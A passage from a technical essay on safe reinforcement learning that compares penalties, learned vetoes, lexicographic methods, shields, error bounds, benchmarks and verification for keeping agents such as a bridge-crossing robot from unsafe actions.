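where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, ρ is the smallest transition probability above zero, and the lag L is the longest wait between an unsafe action and the damage it can cause. Finding a policy within ε of the best takes on the order of SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples, ignoring logarithms. Castellano and colleagues conclude that learning which actions are safe is much easier than learning which are best.

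That conclusion depends on ρ. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the second formula multiplies SA by 100,000, and the first multiplies it by (L + 1)/ρ. The first factor is far smaller for a bridge that fails once in 20 crossings, but at least ten times larger for one that fails once in a million. Until the first fall, the barrier value of crossing the bridge is 0, so the arbiter crosses whenever the task values favour it. When the risk is small, a fixed penalty may therefore never deter the agent, while the learned veto will deter it, but possibly only after a million crossings.

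The experiments in *Assured RL* show that a veto has to cover the arbiter's exploration as well as its preferences, so putting −∞ into the values isn't enough. The agent had to cross a maze in which bumping into a wall was a violation, and the short route led through a corridor where two of the four moves hit a wall. *Assured RL* compared 1,000 Assured Q-learning agents with 1,000 ordinary Q-learning agents that received a reward of −∞ for each bump. Both kinds took about the same time to learn to reach the goal. The assured agents soon stopped hitting walls, but the ordinary ones kept hitting them throughout training, because on one step in ten they explored by picking a random action, whatever its value.

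In the 2021 experiment, a robot moved at constant speed through a square room with an obstacle in the middle. It spent two million episodes learning the barrier before learning to reach a goal. It then reached the goal safely in all 100 test runs at each stage of training. An ordinary Q-learner, which lost 100 points for a collision and gained 100 for reaching the goal, arrived in only 49 of 100 runs after 20,000 episodes, and in 49 again after 50,000. The comparison favors the robot that learned the barrier first, because it had a great deal of extra training. That robot also kept further from the obstacle than it needed to, probably because the program divided the room into cells and one collision from anywhere in a cell ruled out that move for the whole cell.

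A barrier can also enforce some limits above zero. Suppose a robot may have at most three collisions in any run. Castellano and colleagues include in the state the number of collisions still allowed and count only the fourth collision as damage, which turns the limit into a zero-risk constraint on a larger problem. This works for limits that every run must respect, but not for a limit on the average over runs, such as the budget of 0.02 falls per run on the bridge.

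A limit that allows a small risk is harder to learn than one that allows none, because a single accident no longer shows that an option is unacceptable. The paper uses a statistical test that rejects an option once its record is sufficiently more likely under an unacceptable risk than under an acceptable one. Suppose a designer wants to reject bridges with a fall risk above 1 per cent and accepts wrongly rejecting up to 5 per cent of bridges with a risk below 0.5 per cent. By the paper's formula, rejecting a bad bridge takes up to about 1,540 crossings on average, which would include about 15 falls if the risk is just over 1 per cent. The test gives no guarantee for bridges with a risk between 0.5 and 1 per cent.

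The barrier also cannot rank the options when all of them are risky, because a route with a 1 per cent risk and one with a 99 per cent risk both have a value of −∞.

### A veto that allows near-ties

*Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* gives the safety subagent a relative veto, which removes actions that are noticeably worse for safety than the best one available. The method, PSQD for short, works with any number of ranked subagents. With one for safety (Q₁) and one for the task (Q₂), it first computes an indicator,

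$$c(s,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \max_{a'}Q_1(s,a')-Q_1(s,a)\le\varepsilon,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where ε is the slack. The arbiter replaces the safety value with the logarithm of c and adds as usual:

$$Q(s,a)=\ln c(s,a)+Q_2(s,a).$$

A permitted action keeps its task value, since ln 1 = 0, and a forbidden action gets −∞. The agent then chooses at random, with probabilities proportional to the exponential of the sum:

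$$\pi(a\mid s)\;\propto\;c(s,a)\,\exp Q_2(s,a).$$

The exponential alone would leave every action some probability, but multiplying by c makes the probability of a forbidden action exactly zero.

If we ignore the bonus that such agents get for acting randomly, crossing at B has a safety value of −qp and going back has a safety value of 0. The arbiter forbids crossing when qp is greater than ε. With p = 20 and ε = 0.5, it forbids any bridge with a fall risk above 2.5 per cent and permits any safer one. Like the penalty, this method has a threshold, but the threshold doesn't depend on the task reward, so raising the price of a parcel from 10 to 100 doesn't change which bridges the arbiter permits.

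The paper says its method turns a lexicographic problem into one with a single scalar reward, ln c plus the task reward. Vamplew and colleagues argue that no scalar can represent a lexicographic ordering. The two claims are compatible because ln c can be minus infinity, which isn't an ordinary number, and because c depends on safety values that the agent has to learn in its particular environment, so a designer couldn't write this reward down in advance and use it on every bridge.

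The training goes in stages:

1. Each subagent learns alone from its own reward, and the program keeps the data.
2. The safety subagent's values determine which actions are permitted in each state.
3. The program deletes every step with a forbidden action from the task subagent's data.
4. The task subagent relearns its values, assuming that the agent will take only permitted actions from then on.
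5. If there are more subagents, each one in turn relearns under the restrictions of all those above it.

The paper proves that the relearned values converge to the optimal ones under the restrictions if the problem is small enough to store in a table. When there are several safety subagents, they learn in sequence, because if each learned alone, one might permit only moves to the left and another only moves to the right, leaving the arbiter no action to choose. When the second learns within the limits of the first, at least one action always remains.

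The paper's main test has an obstacle shaped like an upside-down U, with the goal above it. The penalty for colliding is at least 10 points per step, and the task subagent loses 5 points on every step until it reaches the top. When the program combined the two separately trained subagents without relearning, the agent never collided, but from some starting points it drove up into the U and got stuck. As in the bridge problem, the task subagent plans a route through a place the arbiter won't enter. After relearning, the agent drove out of the U and around it, and it did about as well as the benchmark, a path-planning program. It could relearn from the old data, without further driving.

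The paper also compared PSQD with five other methods, including a version of Russell and Zimdars's plain sum. One of these kept the indicator c but, instead of vetoing forbidden actions, subtracted 100 points for each one, as much as the agent loses in 20 steps away from the goal. Only PSQD had no collisions while it learned the task. Some of the others earned more task reward because they drove through the obstacle. In a second test, a simulated robot arm had to reach a target without entering a forbidden block. The PSQD arm went around the block, while an arm that added the two subagents' values went through it.

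Results depended heavily on ε. The paper tried eight values, with five runs for each.

| Slack ε | Obstacle avoidance | Progress towards the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.1, 0.25 | Optimal | None |
| 0.63, 1.58 | Near-optimal | Considerable |
| 3.98, 10, 100 | Drives through the obstacle | Optimal |

With too little slack, the safety subagent picks the action by itself, and with too much it has no influence. The designer has to find the range in between by hand. The paper suggests checking the learned safety values in a few important states and choosing a slack ε that excludes the unwanted actions. This is easier than setting a penalty, since only one subagent's values matter, but it still assumes that the designer knows which states to check.

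### Comparing safety before the task

An arbiter can also do without sums. The value-based method of Skalse and colleagues uses the subagents' values one after another:

1. The arbiter starts with all the actions available in the current state.
2. It keeps those whose safety value is within τ of the best, where τ is the slack.
3. Among these, it keeps the ones whose task value is within τ of the best that remains.
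4. It picks one of the survivors at random. Now and then it picks from all the actions instead, in order to explore.
5. Each subagent updates its values. In the version called lexicographic Q-learning, a subagent assumes that the next action will be the best one for itself among those that higher-ranked subagents permit.

At B, crossing has a safety value of −0.05p and going back has a safety value of 0, so step 2 removes crossing if 0.05p is greater than τ. At J, the detour and the bridge both have a safety value of 0, so the agent takes the detour because its task value is higher (8.1, against 6.56 for the bridge). The penalty p only sets the unit in which the designer measures the slack τ.

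Skalse and colleagues note that an algorithm published by Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári in 1998 is the same method with no slack. Without slack, the task subagent can choose only among actions that tie for the highest safety value. Learned values rarely tie exactly, so tiny errors in the safety values could determine the route, and the task subagent would seldom affect it.

They tested a neural-network version of this method, along with two others described below, against three algorithms for constrained problems. In a cart-balancing task, it earned the most reward among the methods that kept the cart in its safe region. In a large grid with unsafe squares, where the agent moved in a random direction one time in ten, it was the safest method but earned no reward.

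The third task was driving through a busy junction, with 10 points for arriving and a cost of 1 for each collision. Every method got better at arriving but still collided about as often as a driver acting at random. Skalse and colleagues call this failing gracefully, because an agent that can't improve on its first objective still improves on the second. The result is alarming for a safety constraint. If the safety subagent hasn't learned which actions are dangerous, ranking safety first has no effect, and the car pursues its destination without avoiding collisions.

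### The price of strict priority

The agent that earned nothing in the grid may have been behaving correctly. Suppose the detour at J carries a one-in-a-billion risk of a fall, and walking back and forth between J and B is the only option with no risk. A strictly lexicographic agent will then pace forever and deliver no parcels, as will an agent under a zero-risk constraint.

Removing the way back from B gets the robot moving, but strict priority can still give up almost all of the task reward for a tiny gain in safety. Suppose the bridge gives way with probability 0.05, as before, and the detour begins with a ledge from which the robot falls with probability 0.0499, on the same step as it would fall from the bridge. Strict priority favours the detour, which prevents one fall in 10,000 runs. If the reward arrives on the third step, the detour is worth 7.70 to the task subagent, compared with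 8.55 for the bridge, and the choice is at least arguable. If the detour takes 100 steps, it is worth only 0.0003, but the agent still takes it, and would even if it were a million steps long. A summing agent would accept the 100-step detour only if the penalty for falling were above about 95,000.

Slack fixes both cases. With p = 100, the safety values of the ledge and the bridge differ by 0.009, so a slack of 0.01 makes them count as tied, and the robot chooses the bridge for its higher task value. The same slack allows a detour with a one-in-a-billion risk but still forbids crossing from B when the robot can turn back, because crossing has a safety value of −5.

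But the repair conflicts with the convergence theorem, which requires τ to be smaller than any gap between two action values. With a slack that small, the agent chooses the ledge again. To get sensible behaviour, the designer must choose a larger τ and give up the guarantee of exact priority.

Skalse and colleagues do have a weaker guarantee for any positive τ. In the limit, the agent's total safety value falls short of the best by at most

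$$\frac{\tau}{1-\gamma}.$$

This is 10τ for γ = 0.9 and 100τ for γ = 0.99. The division by 1 − γ arises because the arbiter allows the slack again at every step.

Suppose a robot walks along a corridor for 50 steps. On each step it can use a slow lane with no risk or a fast lane with a 0.1 per cent chance of a fall. With p = 100, each step in the fast lane lowers the safety value by 0.1, so an arbiter with τ = 0.1 permits every such step. If the robot uses the fast lane all the way, it falls with probability 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or 4.9 per cent. The same arbiter would forbid the bridge, which carries almost exactly the same risk in one step. PSQD checks its slack separately in each state, so risk can accumulate in the same way.

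The obvious remedy is to grant the slack once for the whole run, as Skalse and colleagues' other two methods do. These methods adjust the policy directly instead of ranking actions by value. They first find the best safety score they can reach, k, and then improve the task score while requiring the safety score to stay above k − τ. To enforce this limit, they multiply the safety score by a weight, which they raise when the score is below the limit and lower when it is above. Each method has the convergence guarantees of the learning algorithm it is built on, and one is guaranteed to reach only a local optimum. On the grid where the value-based method earned nothing, these two earned more reward than any other method and were about as safe as most of the constrained ones.

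The arbiter thus uses a weighted sum again, but the program now sets the weights according to how safe the agent turns out to be. Such a sum can enforce a priority in one particular problem, by the finite-policy argument in the previous section.

Granting slack once doesn't fully solve the problem in the corridor. If safety values are undiscounted, a total slack of 0.1 lets the robot take one of its 50 steps in the fast lane. With γ = 0.9, later falls count for so little that the robot can use the fast lane for the last 28 steps, with a total risk of 2.8 per cent. A designer who wants slack to mean a fixed probability of an accident has to leave the safety values undiscounted.

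### The smallest value instead of the sum

Another way to keep the majority from outweighing a single warning is to judge each action by the lowest value any subagent assigns it. *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning* describes this for a car approaching a crosswalk. The car has one subagent per pedestrian, and each subagent receives a reward of 1 if the car gets across, −1 if it hits that pedestrian, and 0 if it runs out of time.

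Suppose there are four pedestrians and one is close to the car. Driving on has a value of 0.9 for each of the three distant pedestrians and −0.5 for the near one, and braking has a value of 0.5 for each of the four. The sums are 2.2 for driving on and 2.0 for braking, so a car that adds the values drives on. The lowest values are −0.5 for driving on and 0.5 for braking, so the car brakes if it compares those instead. The paper describes the minimum as the more risk-averse rule.

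It isn't a veto, though, because each subagent's value already trades collisions against speed. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, arriving after 10 steps is worth 0.904 and arriving after 20 steps is worth 0.818. To save ten steps, the car would accept an immediate collision risk of up to about 4.5 per cent, even with only one pedestrian in the road.

Taking the minimum also requires the subagents' rewards to be comparable. In the bridge example, safety values are at most 0 and task values are at least 0, so the minimum is always the safety value. The agent refuses to cross from B, but at J the two routes tie at 0 and the agent has no reason to prefer the detour. If the designer adds 100 to every safety value, the safety subagent still ranks the actions the same way. But with p = 20, the task value is then always the lower one, and the robot crosses the bridge.

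The paper's main proposal is to train a neural network that adds a correction to the combined values. In a test with ten fishing boats that share a fish stock, summing the boats' separate values scored 12.62, hardly better than the 12.47 from letting every boat take 30 per cent of its local fish each season. The correction raised the score to 13.9. That test involved no safety constraint. In a design that has one, a correction could cancel a finite safety value, whether the arbiter takes a sum or a minimum, but it couldn't cancel a value of minus infinity.

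### A veto from outside the learned values

The vetoes described so far come from learned values, so the agent has to experience some violations first. If engineers already have a model of the environment, they can compute the veto in advance. The component that applies it, usually called a shield or safety filter, sits between the arbiter and the motors and blocks any action that could make a violation unavoidable.

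For a problem with finitely many states, the computation is simple. The program marks every action that can lead directly to a violation. It then marks every action that can lead to a state where all actions are marked, and repeats this step until it finds no more. On the bridge, it marks crossing from B and then stops, because the robot at B can still go back. The marked actions are the ones to which the barrier function assigns −∞. Castellano and colleagues compare the safe region their agent learns with the result of this kind of backward computation.

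The program needs to know only which outcomes are possible, so it treats a bridge that fails once in a million crossings the same as one that fails once in twenty. The robot also doesn't have to fall to learn that a bridge can fail. Castellano and colleagues accept that an agent without a model can't avoid unsafe events during training, but a correct shield prevents all of them if it is in place from the start.

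A shield that blocks only unsafe actions does not reduce the best performance possible under the safety constraint, because it leaves every safe policy available. On the bridge, the shielded robot can earn at most 8.1, while the unrestricted robot can earn 8.55. The difference of 0.45 comes from the zero-risk constraint, so any other method that satisfies the constraint would lose at least as much.

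In practice, an agent can lose more than that in two ways. One is to have the shield attached after training without it. The task subagent's learned values still include the reward for crossing from B, but the shield blocks the crossing, so the robot moves back and forth between J and B and earns nothing. Training with the shield in place solves this, as relearning did for the agent stuck under the obstacle.

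The other is a model that is too cautious. If the engineers can't rule out a rockfall on the detour, the program marks the detour as well, and the robot can only pace. According to Castellano and colleagues, methods that plan for the worst case tend to perform poorly when much about the environment is uncertain. A model can also be too optimistic. If the bridge never fails in the model, the shield lets the robot cross. Learned vetoes can be too optimistic as well.

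To set a large enough penalty for a summing agent, the designer must know how much reward is at stake and the size of the smallest relevant risk. Each alternative replaces this requirement with a different one.

| Design | What the designer or agent has to know | When every action is risky |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier function | Which actions have ever led to a violation | All actions are −∞, so there is no guidance |
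| PSQD | How much safety value to give up in each state (ε) | Permits the actions close to the least risky |
| Lexicographic Q-learning | The ranking of the subagents and the slack τ | Permits the actions close to the least risky |
| Minimum of the values | That all the subagents' rewards are on one scale | Chooses the action with the best worst value |
| Shield | Every outcome that the environment allows | Blocks all actions |

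If a shield blocks every action, the robot still has to do something, and even standing still can be risky, as on a collapsing bridge. One solution is to apply the shield whenever it leaves at least one action available, and to fall back on a lexicographic choice when it doesn't. With this fallback, the designer still has to learn how likely each violation is, at least for the states where the shield blocks every action.

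## Does a guarantee survive when the values are learned?

Every penalty threshold so far assumes that the arbiter knows the exact value of each action. A learning agent has only estimates, and errors in them can send it over the bridge even when the penalty meets the threshold.

If p is 30, the detour at junction J has a summed value of 8.1, and crossing the bridge has a summed value of 8.55 − 0.045 × 30 = 7.2. The margin, which is the difference in value between the best safe action and the best unsafe one, is therefore 0.9. The agent takes the detour as long as each estimated sum is off by less than half the margin, 0.45. Larger errors can reverse the order, for example if the agent underestimates the detour by 0.5 and overestimates the bridge by 0.5.

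Now suppose that only the safety subagent is wrong, having learned a fall probability of q̂ instead of 0.05. The bridge's estimated value is then 8.55 − 27q̂, which is above 8.1 if q̂ is below about 1.7 per cent. A subagent that estimates q̂ by counting falls will make this mistake if it has seen no falls, or only one in more than 60 crossings. The chance of seeing none in 50 crossings is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent. A subagent with that record has learned a risk of zero, so no penalty, including the barrier function's infinite one, has any effect until the first fall.

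A larger penalty does protect against smaller mistakes. With p = 1,000, the agent crosses only if q̂ is below 0.05 per cent, so a single fall in the first 1,000 crossings is enough to deter it. But the penalty multiplies errors as well as risks. If the learned discounted risk of each action can be off by h, the safety values can be off by hp. The margin at J is 0.045p − 0.45, so the agent is certain to choose correctly only if

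$$0.045\,p-0.45>2hp.$$

No penalty satisfies this if h is 0.0225 or more. After 50 crossings, the standard error of the estimated fall probability (roughly, the typical size of the error) is √(0.05 × 0.95/50) = 0.031. Discounting reduces it to 0.028, which is still above 0.0225.

### From one decision to a whole policy

Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, work out how much an agent can lose over a whole run. They consider a greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest estimated value, as the arbiter does when it isn't exploring. Suppose every estimate is within e of the true optimal value. If the agent prefers some action to the best one, its estimate for that action must be at least as high, so the action's true value can be at most 2e lower. The agent can make a mistake of this size on every step, and after discounting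 the losses add up to at most

$$2e+\gamma\,2e+\gamma^{2}\,2e+\dots=\frac{2e}{1-\gamma}.$$

This bound has the same form as that of Skalse and colleagues for an arbiter with slack, because an error of e in every value acts like an unintended slack of 2e. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives a slightly smaller bound, 2γe/(1 − γ), for an agent that estimates the values of states and knows what its actions do. With γ = 0.99, a 1 per cent error in the values can then cause a loss of up to 198 per cent. The survey describes this as pessimistic but finite.

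Singh and Yee's paper doesn't deal with safety, but a bound on violations follows from theirs in a few lines. Let ρ be the discounted risk of the learned policy, and suppose that some policy has no risk at all. Let D be the most task return that any policy can gain over the best riskless one. The learned policy's total, which is its task return minus pρ, can fall short of the best total by at most 2e/(1 − γ). The best total is at least as high as the total of the best riskless policy. The learned policy's expected penalty, pρ, therefore can't exceed its extra task return by more than 2e/(1 − γ), which gives

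$$\rho\le\frac{1}{p}\left(D+\frac{2e}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

For an agent that starts at J with p = 30, D is 0.45 and the bound is (0.45 + 20e)/30. Crossing the bridge has a discounted risk of 0.045, so the bound rules out crossing only if e is below 0.045. This is ten times stricter than the limit of 0.45 for the single decision, because the bound allows for a mistake on every step.

If e stayed the same as p grew, a large enough penalty would push the bound as close to zero as the designer liked. But the safety values are proportional to p, and their errors usually are too. With e = hp, the bound becomes

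$$\rho\le\frac{D}{p}+\frac{2h}{1-\gamma}.$$

(Errors in the task values add another term that shrinks as p grows.) The second term doesn't contain p, so the guarantee has a floor that no penalty can lower. For h = 0.001 and γ = 0.99 the floor is 0.2, so a safety subagent that forecasts every discounted risk to within 0.1 percentage points can guarantee only that the discounted risk is at most 20 per cent. To guarantee 1 per cent, its forecasts would have to be accurate to within 0.005 percentage points.

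The floor limits what the theorem can promise, and most agents will do better. Some won't do much better, though. Suppose the corridor from the previous section, with its slow and fast lanes, is endless and each step in the fast lane has a 0.2 per cent chance of a fall. If the robot uses the slow lane from the next step on, the correct safety values are 0 for the slow lane and −0.002p for the fast one. Suppose it has learned −0.001p for both, so that each is off by 0.001p. The lanes now tie on safety, and a slightly higher task value is enough to put the robot in the fast lane on every step. Its discounted risk is

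$$\frac{0.002}{1-0.99\times0.998}=0.167,$$

which is close to the bound and doesn't depend on p. If the robot walks for long enough, it is certain to fall.

The error e can't be measured directly in a trained agent because, as Singh and Yee point out, that requires the optimal values, which the agent was trying to learn. As a substitute, they offer δ, the largest change when the program recomputes each state's value from the values of the states that follow. The error e is then at most δ/(1 − γ), which puts (1 − γ)² in the denominator of the loss bound. With γ = 0.99, the bound multiplies δ by 20,000. Finding δ also requires checking all states, including dangerous ones the agent has never visited. Singh and Yee add that there were few theoretical guarantees that learning would produce accurate values, and that a small loss in discounted reward can still mean failure at the task.

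### Errors in a learned veto

A veto removes D from the bound, because task values can't outweigh safety values. Let σ be the slack, measured in learned discounted risk. If the learned risks can be off by h, the true risk of a permitted action can exceed the lowest by σ + 2h. The argument for greedy policies then gives

$$\rho\le\frac{\sigma+2h}{1-\gamma}.$$

With no slack, σ is zero and the floor is the same 2h/(1 − γ) as before. In the corridor example, the robot's two lanes tie on safety even without slack, so the veto permits both and the task values put the robot in the fast lane. A veto thus keeps large task rewards from overriding safety, but it doesn't correct inaccurate safety forecasts.

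Making the veto stricter doesn't help with a zero-risk constraint. If forecasts can be off by h, the learned risk of a perfectly safe action may be as high as h. A veto that permits every safe action must therefore permit any action with a learned risk up to h, and its true risk may be as high as 2h. If the designer lowers the limit below h, the veto begins to forbid safe actions, and in some states it may forbid all of them.

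The tabular barrier function avoids this trade-off because it forbids an action only after a real violation. But in a problem too large for a table, a neural network has to generalize to unfamiliar states from similar ones it was trained on, and its output is continuous.

That change can turn a veto back into a weight. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, train an agent that never sees the cost of a violation and has to infer what is safe from an expert's behaviour. Their reward for each step is

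$$I\,r_{\text{task}}+(1-I)\,r_{\text{safety}},$$

where I is the agent's assessment of whether the state is safe, and r_safety is zero or negative. If I is always 0 or 1, an unsafe state earns no task reward, and their theorem ranks actions outside the demonstrations no higher than demonstrated ones. They say that the ranking is no longer guaranteed when I is a probability. If a state has a 10 per cent chance of being safe, a task reward of 100 and a safety reward of −5, the mixture is 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, so a large task reward can again make a probably unsafe state attractive. Papadopoulos and Vouros add a term to the training that pushes the values of doubtful actions below those of similar demonstrated ones. This holds only in expectation, and they acknowledge that individual actions can still end up with higher values.

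### What agents do in benchmarks

Most experiments on this question use simulated robots. In Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in 2019, robots must reach goals, press buttons or push boxes without entering hazardous areas or touching fragile objects. In the first tests, each step with an unsafe contact counted as one violation, and the constrained agents had to average no more than 25 violations per 1,000-step run. An agent could break the rules on one step in forty and still pass. Because these benchmarks allow some violations, passing one is little evidence that an agent can eliminate risk, but failing one suggests that the agent would fail to meet a stricter constraint too.

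Several of the methods tested there use a Lagrangian weight, a penalty that the program raises while the cost is above the limit and lowers while it is below. Over 18 tasks, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) with such a weight removed about 97 per cent of the unconstrained agent's excess cost but kept only 24 per cent of its reward. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which is designed to keep the cost within the limit at every update, removed only about 41 per cent of the excess but kept 78 per cent of the reward. Massiani and colleagues cite these results as a sign that penalties work better in practice than the theory of the time suggested. But these penalties changed throughout training, so the results are weaker evidence for a fixed p.

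Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt and extended the suite in *Safety-Gymnasium*, which reports results for eight constrained algorithms on 20 navigation tasks and six tasks in which a robot must run without exceeding a speed limit. On the running tasks, the average cost exceeded the cost limit in only 4 of 48 cases, and PPO with a Lagrangian weight cut costs by 98 per cent but lost 45 per cent of the reward. On the navigation tasks, the average cost exceeded the limit in 87 of 160 cases, and each algorithm failed on between 6 and 13 tasks. In one task, where a racing car has to press buttons, all eight algorithms exceeded the limit and earned almost no reward.

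Ji and colleagues link the difference to randomness. The navigation tasks vary much more from run to run, and the algorithms' results vary more too. Results varied most with Lagrangian methods, which spent more of their training far above or far below the cost limit than CPO did. Using a PID controller, which responds to the trend in the cost as well as its current level, reduced the time spent far above the limit.

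A theorem about an algorithm applies equally to every program that implements it. But when Ji and colleagues compared different programs for the same algorithms, the details of the code had a large effect on how the cost compared with the limit. On a task where a simple robot steers to a goal, PPO with a Lagrangian weight had a cost of 1.5 times the limit in their program and 0.77 times the limit in OpenAI's. On another task, two programs for an algorithm called FOCOPS had costs of 1.21 and 6.02 times the limit.

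*RECREG* (2026) improves on these results without reaching zero. It tests four methods on the same steering task, averaging over five training runs. The baseline is DreamerV3, an agent that plans with a learned model of its environment and ignores the constraint. The augmented Lagrangian method adjusts a penalty during training. The other two, AMBS and the paper's own DEEP-RECREG, are shields.

| Method | Return | Violation rate |
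|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, unconstrained | 22.2 | 5.6% |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 19.1 | 1.1% |
| AMBS | 16.7 | 0.4% |
| DEEP-RECREG | 17.3 | 0.5% |

The shields violated the constraint less than half as often as the adjusted penalty did, but earned about a tenth less return. The paper suggests that fluctuating penalties made it harder for the Lagrangian method to reduce violations. The difference in violations between the two shields is well within the variation across training runs. If the violation rate is per step, as its size suggests, even the safer shield allowed about four violations in every 1,000 steps.

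The safety subagent's value function is an example of a safety critic, a network that learns to predict future violations. When a critic's estimates determine whether to overrule the task policy, its errors lead directly to violations or needless interventions, which is consistent with the error floor above. The benchmark results can't confirm that these errors cause the floor, because they don't separate them from other causes, such as a backup policy that acts too late.

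Other recent results show some methods breaking the cost limit and others staying safe but earning less reward. On running tasks, *SteinGate* (2026) reports large swings in cost and frequent violations for CPO, especially with the ant and half-cheetah robots. In Ji and colleagues' results, CPO's average cost on those two tasks was only 56 and 23 per cent of the limit. The programs or settings may differ, but an average can also hide swings during training. Another method, EVO, stayed safe in SteinGate's tests but learned slowly and earned less reward. Two others, which include the remaining cost budget in the state, often ran close to the limit and occasionally exceeded it. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares methods on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25. Its best method offers the most favourable overall trade-off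 between return and violations, which is useful progress on keeping cost within a budget but far from a proof that violations never happen.

### Do large penalties make learning harder?

In theory, any penalty above the threshold gives the same optimal policies, but the theorem by Massiani and colleagues does not account for approximation errors. They recommend the smallest sufficient penalty because a very large one can lead to poor exploration or to an ill-conditioned problem, in which small numerical errors have large effects. Larger penalties slowed learning in experiments by Thomas and colleagues and by Nangue Tasse and colleagues, which is consistent with this advice.

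The bridge shows why a penalty only just above the threshold can also fail. Suppose the safety subagent starts with a value of 0 for crossing from B and has a learning rate of 0.1. With p = 50, slightly above the threshold of 44.2, the first fall lowers that value to −5. Each later safe crossing moves it a tenth of the way back to 0, so after eight in a row it is −2.15. The agent then prefers crossing again, because the task value of crossing is 2.21 higher than that of going back. With p = 1,000, the first fall lowers the value to −100, and it takes 37 safe crossings in a row before the agent prefers crossing again. The probability of eight safe crossings in a row is 66 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for 37.

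With a table, the larger penalty makes an accident affect the agent's values for longer. With a neural network, the same update can also change the values of states that merely look similar. If 1 per cent of the drop of 100 carries over to the detour, the detour's value falls by 1, more than twice the 0.45 difference between the two routes' task values. An agent with large penalties may therefore avoid harmless actions, and if it stops trying them, it won't collect the experience that would correct the mistake. The augmented Lagrangian approach keeps the penalty as small as it can and raises it when needed, but the changing penalty seems to have caused problems of its own in the *RECREG* results.

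### Testing the finished agent

One way round the errors in the values is to stop training and measure how often the resulting policy fails. If its true probability of a violation per run is q, it completes n independent runs without one with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. To find an upper limit with 95 per cent confidence, we set this equal to 0.05 and solve for q:

$$q=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

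With no violations in 3,000 runs, q is at most about 0.1 per cent. Showing that q is below one in a million would take about three million runs without a violation. Castellano and colleagues' robots reached their goal safely in all 100 test runs, which is consistent with a failure rate of up to 3 per cent. With fifty safe runs the limit would be 5.8 per cent, which is too high to rule out the original bridge.

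The bound holds whatever the rewards, the penalties or the accuracy of the values, provided that the policy stays fixed and runs in use resemble the test runs. If a warehouse changes its floor plan, or someone trains the robot further, the 3,000 runs no longer support the bound. The test is also unreliable if the designer tries many policies and keeps one that passes. If 20 policies each fail once in 1,000 runs on average, each has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 runs without a failure, and the chance that at least one does is 64 per cent. Even a failure rate of 0.1 per cent would mean about ten falls a day for a company whose robots make 10,000 deliveries a day.

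Formal verification can cover states that no test has visited. A program called a verifier takes a trained network and a range of inputs, and tries to prove that the output has some property over the whole range. Suppose the bridge agent observes the wind speed x, between 0 and 10, and that the network's estimate of the detour's margin over the bridge is

$$m(x)=0.3+0.2\max(0,x-2)-0.15\max(0,x-4).$$

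The verifier has to show that m(x) is always above zero. If it takes the worst case of each term separately, it gets a lower bound of 0.3 + 0 − 0.9 = −0.6, which is too low to prove this. It can instead split the range at 2 and 4, where the two max terms switch on. In each part m(x) is a straight line, so its lowest value is at one end, and the verifier only has to check 0, 2, 4 and 10. The lowest value at these points is 0.3, which proves that the agent prefers the detour at every wind speed in the range.

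Each max term in a network can be on or off, so a network with n of them has up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 terms. Verifiers can dismiss many cases together, but exact proofs are practical mainly for small networks. The proof also covers only the network, so it can show that the agent takes the detour but not that the detour is safe. To prove that the detour is safe, the verifier needs a model of the environment, as a shield does. If a robot navigates by camera, the verifier also needs a description of every image the robot might see.

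### Pessimism about the unseen

None of these checks helps an agent that meets something new while it is still learning. The obvious remedy is for the safety subagent to assume danger until it has evidence of safety. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) prove a theorem based on this idea in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*.

The agent gives some weight to every environment that a computer program could simulate, with more weight for shorter programs, and it shifts the weights as evidence comes in. The rewards it receives lie between 0 and 1, but its models also allow for a reward of −L, where L is large. Once it has come to expect high rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new and a great deal to lose. One or more mentors (trusted human operators or programs) can take over from the agent.

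On each step, the agent works as follows:

1. It calculates the expected value of its best plan, on a scale from −L to 1.
2. If this value is −1 or lower, a mentor chooses the action.
3. Otherwise, a randomly chosen mentor sometimes takes over for a while, so that the agent can learn from it. These periods become rarer and longer over time.
4. The rest of the time, the agent takes the action with the highest expected value.

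Suppose no one has ever crossed the bridge. Among the possible programs, some agree with everything the agent has seen so far but give a reward of −L forever after the first crossing. No evidence counts against them, so they keep some share P of the total weight. If the agent crossed, the value of its situation would be at most

$$(1-P)\times1+P\times(-L)=1-(L+1)P.$$

This is −1 or lower if P is at least 2/(L + 1). With P = 0.001, an L of 1,999 is enough. The agent acts for itself only when its best action has a value above −1, so it won't be the first to cross.

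P depends on how simple the event is to describe. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent never triggers the event before a mentor does, provided that

$$L\ge2^{K+C},$$

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the event. As with the thresholds for the bridge, the penalty has to exceed the possible gain divided by the probability of harm. Here, though, the probability comes from the agent's initial beliefs, so the designer doesn't need to know how often the bridge fails and the agent doesn't need to see a fall.

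The guarantee covers actions that no mentor has taken, but not all harmful outcomes. For example, the theorem can prevent the agent from crossing a bridge, because crossing is an action. A fall is a possible result of that action, and if a simple description covers it, the theorem ensures only that a mentor takes over after it has happened. The protection also weakens as an event becomes familiar. If the mentors cross the bridge regularly and it fails once in a million crossings, the agent will learn from their successes that crossing is fine.

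A second theorem shows that caution need not ruin performance. At all but a shrinking fraction of steps, the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor or better. "Eventually" may be a long time. With a discount factor of 0.99, the schedule in the theorem leaves mentors in control for roughly 70 per cent of the steps around the millionth step, and still for about a quarter of them around the billionth. The expected number of steps on which the agent hands over for safety is at most

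$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac{1}{w},$$

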